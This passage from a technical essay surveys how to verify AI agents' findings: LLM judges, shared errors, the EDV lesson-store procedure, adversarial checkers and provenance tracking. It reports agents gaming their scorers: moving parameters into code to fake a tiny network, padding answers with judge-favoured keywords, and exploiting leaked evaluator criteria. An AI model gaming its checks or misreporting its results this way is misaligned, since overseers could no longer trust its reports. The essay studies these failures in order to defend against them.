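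The study also includes a check that can detect shared errors without an answer key. A developer gives both judges a claim and its opposite in separate questions, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check misses shared errors when both judges accept a false claim and reject its opposite. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false.

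### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge may also favor an answer because it wrote that answer, which is called self-preference. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one benchmark, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. Because the comparison was with other judges rather than with the truth, a model that had written the better answer could look biased.

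Hiding the author's name does not reliably stop a model from favoring its own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling a judge whether an answer is its own can bias it in either direction. But *UDA* describes earlier work in which large models favored their own answers more when the names were hidden, perhaps because a model's own style is familiar to it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the answers and the data used in later training.

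Replacing the judge should remove most self-preference, because the new judge did not write the answer, but errors that both models share will remain. A model from another vendor may have no bias toward the note about the stale cache and still rate a stale cache as the most plausible explanation.

### When another model does help

The results so far may be too pessimistic for some kinds of finding. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models solve problems and check one another's solutions. The study included 37 models overall. They measured the gain from checking as the share of approved solutions that are correct minus the share of solutions that were correct before checking. In the write-back example, the judge cut the share of errors from 30% to 16% before any feedback, which is a gain of 14 percentage points by this measure.

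Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking solutions by others in their family, and most from checking solutions by models in other families. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Part of the advantage of checking other families may arise because the strongest models often had weaker partners outside their own family, and weaker partners make more errors to catch.

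Checking also helped more with logic puzzles and mathematics than with questions that depend on factual knowledge. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. This fits the GPT judges' poor results on Haiku's factual answers. A second model would probably do better with a finding such as "this formula counts refunds twice" than with "the checkout test fails because of a stale cache", because it can work through the formula but can't check the claim about the cache from the sentence alone.

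In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. A review by the model that wrote the material, in a fresh session, and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 45% to 57% of the errors, depending on which runs were chosen. Two fresh-session reviews by the original model found 30% to 43%.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a good reviewer rather than because it differed from the original model. On the 29 pieces with usable results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than the original model reviewing alone. The two reviewers in the mixed pair also tended to miss the same errors. Together they found 57% of the errors, but would have found 64% if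 their misses had been independent. The study was small, and its automatic scoring may have undercounted the errors the original model found, because it relied on Korean keywords and the model wrote many of its reviews in English.

A simpler option is to ask the same model again without the earlier conversation. Brilliant argues that this can make the judge's errors more independent, because the judge no longer sees the reasoning that led to the mistake. He cites a study of 14 models that often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when someone else presented them. In Song's experiment, however, a fresh session raised the overall review score only from 27.1% to 28.6%, which could easily be chance. A fresh session still uses the same weights, and if the judge sees only the finding, it may also lack the test log that could have exposed the mistake.

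Accuracy on the relevant kind of finding is a better basis for choosing a judge than the vendor's name. A sample of findings with known answers is enough to measure how lenient a candidate is and how often it repeats the producer's mistakes.

### Tests and documents as judges

Running a test or retrieving a document can add evidence that a second opinion lacks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judges that decide using only the text they receive and judges that first gather evidence, for example by running code, inspecting files or searching for sources. A model that only reads the cache note has to rely on the note and its own weights, while running the test gives it an observation found in neither.

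Suppose a judge reruns the checkout test five times *without* clearing the cache. If a stale cache is to blame, the test should keep failing. If the timing bug is to blame, the test passes 45% of the time, so there is a 95% chance that it passes at least once in five runs. A single pass would be strong evidence against the cache theory, even if many models had found it convincing.

Gathering evidence does not always help. You et al. found that it produced uneven gains on benchmarks based mostly on which answer people would prefer, where there may be little to look up.

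Tests can also repeat the producer's error. A software test consists of an input and an expected result. If a model wrote the expected result, that part is still the model's opinion, even though the computer runs the program. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that when models wrote both parts, their programs' pass rates exceeded the true rates by up to 40%. The excess was at most 5% when the models' tests used random inputs and a correct program supplied the expected results.

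The order of work matters as well. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs and had five models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Asking models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap. The tests written after the code often triggered the fault, so they probably failed to catch it because their expected results were wrong. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find.

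*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found the same effect in a more extreme form. Only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug, and many others treated the buggy behavior as correct. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers inspected model-written changes to open-source projects by hand and found that a high pass rate on the projects' own tests did not guarantee correct code either.

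A judge that designs its check around a finding runs a similar risk. After reading that a stale cache broke the checkout test, a judge would naturally clear the cache and rerun the test, which the timing bug would let pass 45% of the time. A judge that knew only that the test was failing might first rerun it without clearing the cache, which is the more informative experiment.

Retrieved documents fail in other ways. A document from the agent's own wiki, or a page someone wrote from the agent's report, shares the finding's evidence root and so is not an independent check. Even a document unconnected to the agent may contain a common misconception that the model also learned in training. The judge and the producer would then make the same mistake, although neither copied it from the other.

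## Extracting findings from independent runs

A judge usually starts from a finding the producer has already drawn from one run. An alternative is to attempt the task several times and write a finding only after comparing the runs. If an agent blames a stale cache in one run but gets the checkout test to pass reliably in another without touching the cache, the comparison can expose the bad guess before anyone stores it.

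Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap*, turned this idea into a procedure called Execute–Distill–Verify (EDV). The self-confirmation trap occurs when an agent mistakes a wrong but self-consistent run for a success, stores a lesson from it, and repeats the error whenever it retrieves the lesson. In their example, an agent changing a flight booking keeps trying to pay with a travel certificate, unaware that certificates cannot be used to change an existing reservation. Each step looks sensible to the agent, so it may approve the run and store the mistake as experience.

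The agent judges its own runs leniently. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is because the agent reviews each run with the same misunderstanding that spoiled the run.

### From four runs to a stored lesson

EDV uses three models: MiniMax-M2.1, Mimo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7. For each task, it picks two of them at random as executors, and each makes two runs. The third model compares the four runs and picks the best one, judging first by compliance with the rules, then by accuracy, then by efficiency. It also drafts up to five lessons, each of which must refer to events in the logs and describe a situation, a risk and an action.

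The two executors then review each draft, under instructions to reject it unless the runs contain concrete evidence for it. If both approve, the lesson goes into a store that all three models share. If only one approves, the lesson goes into that model's private store, and if neither does, EDV discards it.

The comparison is most useful when the runs differ. Suppose the agent retries the certificate in three runs and pays by credit card in the fourth. The third model can then compare the results of two payment methods for the same booking, which is close to a small experiment. If all four runs ended in the same loop, the logs would contain evidence only of what fails. EDV stored the lesson "Certificates are invalid for updates; use credit/gift cards" from runs of this task.

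The private stores bring back part of the problem, because a lesson that one executor rejected can still reach the model that approved it, and that model will later apply it. But the split vote does seem informative. When Zhu and colleagues put every lesson into the shared store instead, the share of tasks solved in a retail test fell from 88.6% to 85.7%.

### How much the procedure helps

In an audit of lessons stored for retail customer-service tasks, people rated EDV's lessons 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and grounding in the evidence. Lessons from ReasoningBank, a method in which a single agent writes lessons from its own runs, scored 3.72. People also rated the potential harm from reusing a lesson, at 0.51 for EDV and 1.08 for ReasoningBank. The audit compared whole methods, so EDV's better ratings could come from the extra runs or the third model as well as from the approval step.

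On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, EDV solved 86.6% of tasks on the first attempt, averaged over the three. The individual models solved 76.4% to 79.6% without memory and 79.0% to 81.9% with ReasoningBank.

Part of that lead comes from model choice rather than better lessons. EDV also records which model does best on each kind of task and assigns new tasks accordingly. A baseline that only chose the model in this way solved 83.5%. Model choice therefore accounts for about four points of EDV's seven-point lead over the best single model without memory, which leaves about three for the memory.

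Zhu and colleagues also added the parts of EDV one at a time on the retail tasks:

| Executors | Who drafts lessons | Who approves them | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The executor | Nobody | 83.3% |
| One | The executor | The executor | 83.2% |
| One | The executor | Another model | 84.5% |
| Two | An executor | The executors | 85.9% |
| Two | A third model | The third model | 87.1% |
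| Two | A third model | The executors | 88.6% |

Self-approval added nothing, as one would expect from a lenient judge. The other steps each added 1.2 to 1.5 points, but these gains are hard to interpret individually. The single executor was always MiniMax-M2.1, while the two-executor configurations rotated all three models, so the increase from 84.5% to 85.9% combines the effects of more runs and more models.

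Chance alone can also produce differences of this size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a software-repair benchmark and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis implies that the benchmark must be run about 9 times to detect a two-point gain and about 36 times to detect a one-point gain. The full 5.3-point gap between the top and bottom rows is harder to attribute to chance, though the models differ between those rows too.

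The lessons transferred only modestly to unfamiliar material. Mind2Web tests agents on recorded web tasks, some from kinds of websites that are absent from the training tasks. On those, EDV got 39.6% of individual steps right, and the next best method got 38.7%. But a task counts as solved only if every step is right, and by that measure EDV solved 4.71% of the 912 tasks while Mimo-V2-Flash with ReasoningBank solved 5.05%, a difference of three tasks. (Both figures are low partly because the setup showed the models only ten candidate elements per page, which capped the possible score at about 18%.)

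Keeping wrong lessons out seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues planted coherent but wrong lessons that made up 10% of ReasoningBank's store, success on the retail tasks fell from 82.5% to 77.2%. The same model had solved 78.1% without memory, so the bad lessons wiped out the benefit of the good ones. However, the researchers wrote these lessons to be wrong, and an agent's own mistakes may do less damage.

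### Two runs that read the same note

The four runs behind an EDV lesson are not fully independent. The executors may retrieve earlier lessons while EDV is still building the store, so all four runs can start from the same wrong lesson. The reviewers then judge the draft from the same evidence without rerunning anything. EDV also appends new lessons without merging duplicates, so a lesson that shaped the runs could be stored again as a second entry.

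The checkout note shows how much harm this can do. Suppose an agent that investigates the failure itself reaches the right verdict about the cache 80% of the time, and two agents investigate separately and both blame the cache. Each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so if the agents' errors are independent, the two verdicts together have a ratio of 16. That raises the probability of the cache theory from 50% to 94%.

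Now suppose that both agents first retrieve the entry "Checkout test fails because of stale cache." Each has a 70% chance of simply adopting it and a 30% chance of investigating. If the note is right, an agent agrees with it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.94. If it is wrong, the agent still agrees with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.76. The two agreeing verdicts together have a ratio of only

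$$\left(\frac{0.94}{0.76}\right)^2 \approx 1.53$$

which moves even odds to about 60%. (This leaves aside whatever the note itself is worth.) It would take seven agreeing runs of this kind to match one agent that had never seen the note.

An agent in this example contradicts the note only if it has investigated, so its disagreement counts 4 to 1 against the cache theory, just as it would if the agent had never seen the note. EDV's rule that one rejection keeps a lesson out of the shared store therefore makes sense, although a reviewer who only rereads the logs has investigated much less than an agent that runs the test.

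A shared store can also pass on habits that nobody wrote down as findings, but the evidence is weak. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, filled a store with runs chosen by an evaluator that preferred long answers. Agents that later retrieved those runs picked up the preference when they used an older DeepSeek model, but not when they used a newer one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also showed no effect in a single exploratory test. A preference for authoritative phrasing did not carry over in any of 15 controlled runs.

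### A confirmation that confirmed little

Agents can reach the same result without copying it and still provide almost no separate evidence. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) describes a case from CORAL, a research system whose agents share notes and past attempts. The agents were rewriting an XML parser in assembly language. One improved the parser, and a second started from the improved code. Both then added the same check for duplicate attribute names and submitted it two minutes apart. The two changes were nearly identical, even using the same name for a helper function, and both scored 8.74. The second agent filed its result as an independent confirmation.

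The second agent had not seen the first agent's change because it had last read the shared log before the first agent submitted. But both agents used the same model and starting code, and the same evaluator scored them. The second result confirmed that nearly identical code gets the same score. It could not reveal, for example, a mistake in how the evaluator tests duplicate attributes. Both agents noticed the duplication afterwards, but within minutes they duplicated each other's work again on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it.

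Hiding agents' work from one another would not have been enough. Zhang and colleagues built a system in which an advisor assigns a different experiment to each of several isolated parallel workers. When the researchers withheld the assignments, three workers all added the same text-decoding feature to the same code, and none improved its score. Later in that run, two workers submitted files that differed only in one label name.

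### Sampling one model again

One model's mistakes tend to recur because each new sample comes from the same weights. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often they recur by having two Qwen3 models answer each question eight times. The models can work with or without a written chain of reasoning, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. The table shows the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical.

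| Questions | Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | 8B | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 32B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Graduate science, four options | 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Graduate science, four options | 32B | 0.74 | 0.61 |

On the science questions, random choice among the three wrong options would give 0.33. The mathematics questions had no fixed set of wrong options, yet with reasoning a model repeated the same wrong answer about half the time. Reasoning made the models wrong less often, but when they were wrong, their repeated answers were more likely to look like confirmation.

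More samples can even make matters worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, further samples only reinforce the wrong vote. For example, if a model answers a particular yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, the majority of nine answers is right only 27% of the time.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran tool-using agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires search and multi-step work. It calculated the intraclass correlation, which here is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same question. For GPT-5, this ranged from 0.63 to 0.77, depending on question difficulty. By the effective-number formula, four such runs are roughly equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent ones. For the older GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the correlation was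 0.30, so four runs were equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a good sign because it means the agent behaves predictably. But the same consistency makes each extra run less informative as corroboration. The estimate is rough because the correlation measures whether each run succeeded, not which mistake the agent made, and because some questions are hard for every agent.

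Using several models helps to the extent that their errors differ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Each model had its own typical error on each question, and its repeated answers scattered almost independently around that error, so averaging them removed the scatter but not the typical error. Typical errors were also strongly correlated between models, at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

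Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. They report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two diverse agents can match or exceed 16 identical ones. This depends on what makes the agents diverse. When only the personas in their prompts differed, two agents that voted solved 87.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, while 16 agents without that variety solved 89.7%. The base models were small, and a gain in accuracy does not show how much weight the agents' agreement deserves.

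### When a run counts as separate evidence

A further run provides substantial separate evidence for a finding if it meets four conditions:

- The agent has no access to the finding or to anything derived from it.
- It starts with a fresh context.
- Its likely sources of error differ from those of the earlier run.
- Something outside the models determines the outcome.

Deleting the finding from the prompt may not meet the first condition, because the same claim, such as the cache theory, might also appear in a code comment, a summary or a task description. In Ward's case, an earlier agent's decision reached later agents through a shared document, under Ward's name.

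A fresh context matters even if nobody has written anything down. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined the answers a model gives when a developer asks for them at several points in one line of reasoning. These answers share most of their history, so their errors are correlated, and their agreement shows only that the model's answer is stable. Zhang and colleagues' system enforces fresh contexts by starting every agent in a new session, deleting the workers' saved conversations between trials, and using file permissions to keep workers out of one another's folders.

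As with judges, models from different vendors can make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information connects the two. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, just over half of the errors were false reports of a contradiction. Varying the method may reduce shared errors more than varying the model. For example, one agent could repeat the checkout test without clearing the cache, while another logs the order in which the two competing parts of the program finish. A wrong theory about the cache would then be accepted only if two quite different measurements both supported it.

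The outside outcome can be a test result, a measured score or a booking system's rejection of a certificate. It must also be recorded carefully. Zhang and colleagues' system distinguishes a change that ran correctly without improving the score from one that crashed, because a crash is weak evidence about whether the idea was sound.

EDV meets these conditions only in part. Its executors are different models and act in a real test environment, but they may have read earlier lessons, and the model that later applies a lesson also serves as an executor. A model's blind spot can therefore affect its runs, its review and its later work. An additional test that withholds the lesson and uses a model from outside the pool would be more informative than another approval.

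Withholding notes from every run would discard useful information. In another CORAL run, an agent reread a note more than two hours old, found that the leading program lacked a formatting feature described in the note, and restored the feature. The best score rose from 88.46 to 89.01. Agents doing ordinary work can keep their notes, and a developer can use a few runs without notes for findings where a mistake would have serious consequences.

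## Assigning someone to refute a finding

The reviewers in EDV reject a lesson when the runs contain no evidence for it, but they do not look for evidence against it. A developer can instead assign a judge to prove the finding wrong.

Adversarial independence means that the judge's task and incentive are to refute the finding, and that the producer cannot choose, instruct or stop the judge. A producer that controls the judge can direct it to harmless questions, or replace it when it objects. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes that scientific claims made with agents' help should come with evidence of an attempted refutation. Agents have made such attempts easy, so researchers have less excuse for skipping them.

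### Three kinds of independence

IEEE Std 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence between builders and checkers: technical, managerial and financial. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts all three to agents.

| Independence | Between organizations | Between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers did not help build the system | The judge does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may use a different model |
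| Managerial | A separate organization decides what to check and how | The builder's control program does not start, configure or stop the judge |
| Financial | The developers do not control the checkers' budget | The judge's objective does not depend on the builder's success |

A critic can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. If a coding agent launches a second agent to review its note, the reviewer may have a fresh context, but the coding agent still writes the reviewer's instructions and decides what to do with the reply. A judge from another company has the same incentive as the builder if it is rewarded whenever the software ships.

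Under Sion and April's rules, a builder's tests never count as evidence by themselves. The judge writes its first tests from the specification before seeing the code, so the code cannot influence them. It keeps its tests secret and gives the builder only counterexamples, each consisting of an input, what the program did, and the requirement it broke. The judge never repairs the code, because that would make it a second builder.

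Sion and April tested part of this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 build each of three small software services five times from written specifications and write its own tests. They then counted how many of 46 planted faults different sets of tests caught.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh context, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh context, from the specification and then the code | 95.4% |
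| GPT-5.5 in a fresh context, from the specification and then the code | 85.1% |

The builder's code was correct in all 15 runs, but its tests covered only what it had thought of. For example, it correctly tied certain records to the user rather than the login session, but never tested this. Two planted faults tied those records to the session instead. The builder's tests missed them in all ten trials, while the best set of tests caught them in six.

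Some of the gain may come from extra effort. The judges that read the code also received altered versions of the program that their tests had missed, and could add tests to catch those versions. The builder did not get this help. The study also compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it wrote weaker tests.

The study did not test managerial or incentive independence. Two other parts of the framework are only designs: a contract listing what the judge must demonstrate, which a person approves in advance, and a report on what remains unverified.

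### A checker that never sees the original

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system with both an attacker and an independent checker. In its autonomous mode, one agent picks an open problem and writes a program that scores solutions. A second agent looks for errors in the task and tries to construct invalid solutions that the scoring program would accept. Other agents then search for a better solution. Finally, a fresh agent receives only the problem statement and the best solution, and writes its own checker. Software that no agent can edit runs these steps in order, so the agents proposing solutions cannot choose or stop the ones checking them.

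The attacker caught a serious error in the first of three runs. The agent that set the task had taken 215 words as the record size for an error-correcting code. The attacker found a 223-word code on a public leaderboard, downloaded it and confirmed it was valid. Without this check, the system could have reported an already public result as a discovery.

The independent checker, a separately written program, gave the same value as the scoring program in all three runs. But every run tied a known record, so there was no false discovery for the checker to catch. The check cost only 19 cents in the first run.

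All the checks missed one error. The second run searched for a sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any input) that handles 31 inputs with fewer than the record 180 comparisons. The agent that wrote the task reversed the scoring range, so a network with 179 comparisons would have scored below the record. The automatic validation never tested whether better solutions scored higher, and the attacker assumed that they did. The final checker receives only the highest-scoring solution, so a record-breaking network would never have reached it. Hiding the scoring program from the checker kept that program's errors out of the checker's code, but also prevented the checker from noticing this one.

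### Arguing for and against

LLM judges often read code too favorably. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained production credentials and silently discarded every error. The judge praised the error handling as defensive.

Wahi proposes dividing the work among four roles. An Examiner lists the facts and may not score them. An Advocate argues for the highest score those facts support, and a Challenger argues against it. If the Challenger demonstrates a serious defect, such as a memory leak, a fixed rule caps the score, so nobody can argue that the defect is unimportant. An Adjudicator checks the Challenger's claims against the facts and gives its reasons before it gives a score.

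Wahi has not run this design and warns that a debate can raise confidence without raising accuracy. Only the effect of the answer's order has been measured. When an ordinary judge had to give its reasons before its score, exact agreement with reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A model produced most of those reference scores, so the gain in agreement with people is less certain.

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, ran a pipeline with somewhat similar roles to look for security flaws and other software defects. Some agents argued that a suspected flaw was real while others tried to disprove it. The first agents to try to disprove it saw only the claim, so the argument for it could not sway them. The pipeline rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates, and four of the survivors received official vulnerability numbers. Agarwal developed the procedure during the work and assigned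 many of the rejections to stages afterwards, so the percentages are approximate. The high rejection rate also doesn't show that the rejections were correct.

Two of Agarwal's cases show how attackers can fail. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, more than 80 agents, including dedicated attackers, accepted a flaw that did not exist. A fresh agent then compiled the software, tested it and refuted the claim. The attackers had probably shared the original misreading of the code, which an instruction to be hostile doesn't correct. Haiku had similarly improved its stored grades only slightly when told to attack its own answers. In the other case, the attackers unanimously rejected a flaw in an image-color library. Agarwal later revived the finding, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number.

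### When the attacker is wrong

Telling a judge to attack may make it less lenient, but also more likely to reject correct findings. Both effects determine how much its verdict is worth. With leniency $\ell$ and sensitivity $s$ defined as in the write-back model, the likelihood ratios are

$$\text{finding survives: } \frac{s}{\ell} \qquad\qquad \text{finding rejected: } \frac{1-s}{1-\ell}$$

Suppose an ordinary judge passes 90% of correct findings and 60% of wrong ones, so a correct finding is 1.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. If an attacker assigned to refute findings passes 80% of correct ones and 40% of wrong ones, its approval is stronger evidence, because a correct finding is twice as likely to pass. Its rejections are also informative, since it rejects wrong findings three times as often as correct ones. But if the attacker objects to nearly everything because that is its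 role, and passes 10% of both correct and wrong findings, its verdict carries no information.

An agent assigned to refute a finding can invent objections. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 develop results in economic theory and OpenAI's Codex try to break them. Codex overturned three claims that Koren had initially believed, but it also produced many false objections, treating standard conventions as errors or demanding needless generality. Koren reports only one worked example and does not count the false objections.

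There are better numbers for code review. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models rejected many more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and found a much smaller effect. After Farrag corrected errors in the answer key, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. They accepted about 1% of buggy programs either way.

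Even a low rate of false rejections matters when most findings are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a bug. At Farrag's rates, reviewers who must also propose a fix would reject nearly all 10 and about five of the 90 correct ones. They would judge 95 of the 100 correctly, but about a third of their rejections would be mistaken.

Some designs therefore also check the attacker's objections. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), which looks for weaknesses in scientific papers, an author agent can answer each criticism with evidence from the paper. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, had one model referee mathematical conjectures and counted its serious objections only if a different model upheld them. A false objection can still be counted if both models misread the conjecture in the same way.

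### Producers that learn the judge's criteria

A producer that knows how the judge decides can satisfy the judge without improving the finding. In Ganesan's experiments, agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent moved four of the network's five parameters into the program code as constants, then reported a network with one parameter. In two of the four cases, the agents had disclosed the exploit in their notes before Ganesan found it, so reading those notes is an additional check that takes little effort.

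An automated system can work out the judge's criteria even if nobody reveals them. Wahi describes one that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score. It found that the judge favored certain keywords and had the agent wrap every explanation in standard phrases containing them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

Repeated attempts weaken an approval even if the producer learns nothing from the rejections. With the attacker that passes 40% of wrong findings and 80% of correct ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the producer may submit three versions and the attacker judges each independently, a wrong finding gets through at least once 78% of the time and a correct one 99% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 1.3. Wahi's system allows three attempts and gives the producer the judge's objections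 after each. Wahi concedes that a version accepted on the third attempt may just be better targeted at the judge.

A private evaluator reduces this problem. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a system in which coding agents repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. The agents know the objective and the rules but cannot see the evaluator's code or test cases. When they submit a program, they learn only whether it is valid and how well it scored. Their instructions forbid looking at the evaluator, and software blocks them from opening its files. Where possible, the evaluator also runs as a separate service.

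Ai and colleagues compared private and visible evaluators on a task that required a program to filter noisy signals. They also tested the finished programs on new kinds of signal and noise.

| System | Original cases, private | Original cases, visible | New kinds, private | New kinds, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.664 | 0.793 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.708 | 0.789 | 0.731 | 0.711 |
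| EvoTrias | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.741 | 0.721 |

Seeing the evaluator raised every score on the original cases, by 0.093 on average. On new kinds of signal, the average gain was only 0.009, and two of the three systems did slightly worse. Those losses are small, and each figure comes from three runs. The single CORAL agent kept about half of its gain, probably because the evaluator's code also helped it understand the task. On a geometry puzzle with only one case to solve, seeing the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%.

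### CRUCIBLE and leaked criteria

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, measured what a producer can gain from three kinds of knowledge about its evaluator. They built CRUCIBLE, a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The evaluator was a language model that checked whether each report covered a list of key facts and whether the report's citations supported its sentences. People wrote the list as questions and answers, without using a language model.

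Designing a system with the evaluator's measures in mind seemed to help. CRUCIBLE, which was designed this way, scored 16% to 100% higher than GINGER, a similar system designed for a different evaluation. But the two systems differ in other ways, so this is the weakest of the three comparisons.

In the second test, CRUCIBLE ran its draft sentences through the evaluator's own prompts and dropped any whose citations failed. This raised its citation score by 18% to 20%. In the third test, CRUCIBLE received the evaluator's list of key facts, and its coverage of them rose by 44% to 59%. With both the prompts and the list, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1 on every measure.

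The reports did not become nearly perfect. In an informal comparison on one topic, the researchers disagreed about whether a basic report or one that used the leaked information contained more relevant facts. One of them found the citations in the second report more faithful, so part of the improvement may have been real.

Later results from TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, suggest how this could mislead developers. When a language model judged the citations, filtering them raised the score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a separate TREC task where people judged the citations, scores for different versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, but people might have noticed differences between the filtered versions that the automatic scores did not show.

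Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit a system to a platform that keeps the criteria hidden. But hiding the criteria may not be enough. CRUCIBLE generated some of the questions on the human-written list without access to it, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. If a language model writes the judge's criteria, a producer based on a similar model could match even more of them.

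### Critiques and counterexamples

A reproducible counterexample should carry more weight than a written critique. A reviewer of the checkout note might write that intermittent failures often come from timing bugs. That is a good reason to investigate, but it would apply equally to a failure that the cache did cause. If the reviewer instead records that the test passed without anyone clearing the cache, another agent can repeat the experiment. Because the failure is intermittent, the reviewer should also record how many runs it took.

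Koren found that genuine objections usually included a counterexample or identified a step that did not follow. In Farrag's study, Claude Haiku rejected a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and gave evidence that a developer can check without trusting Haiku. It showed that the inputs 35 and 21 made the program call itself forever with the same arguments, then proposed a fix that returned the correct answer, 7.

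Counterexamples can also correct the answer key. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier audit and that the study had counted as correct, so reviewers who had seemed overcritical for rejecting them were right. Asking for an explanation and a fix seemed to raise false rejections by 5.4 percentage points before this correction and by 2.2 points after it.

A reviewer's proposed fix can also serve as evidence. Jin and Chen run both the original program and the fixed version, and can reverse the rejection if the results don't support it. In Farrag's replication, their method reversed only 62 of 195 false rejections, so a runnable fix makes a critique easier to test but does not prove that the original program was wrong.

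Even a counterexample can come from a faulty test. In Sion and April's study, the strictest set of tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of these blocks came from a fault in the researchers' software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. One builder recognized the error from the counterexamples and left its code unchanged. After the researchers fixed the fault, the tests still blocked correct programs in eight runs, partly because some checked for behavior that the specification did not require. A judge should therefore have to show that its test ran properly and that the specification supports the expected result.

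Having a reader approve a change does not replace running the test, either. In Wahi's system, the judge only read the proposed changes, and it approved six that later made performance worse. One of them cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system detected the damage by measuring performance again, and then undid all six changes.

Many findings have no decisive counterexample. One long conversation does not refute "this user prefers short answers", and nobody can rerun last month's server outage. When someone writes an objection to such a finding, it is better to lower the finding's weight or gather more evidence than to delete it. *FALCA* (2026), which trains agents for long web searches, gives its attacker similar instructions. The attacker must distinguish a firm contradiction from missing evidence when deciding whether to reject an answer, and it may not let an answer stand merely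 because its searches found nothing.

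## Tracing findings to their sources and counting the sources

Gathering more evidence for a doubtful finding helps only if the evidence is new. Bara proved that the text of two notes is generally not enough to determine whether they share an origin, so the knowledge base has to record each note's provenance, or where it came from. These provenance records form a graph in which each finding links back to whatever the agent used to write it, such as a test result, a document or another finding. The links eventually lead to the finding's evidence roots, which are records that don't derive from anything else in the store.

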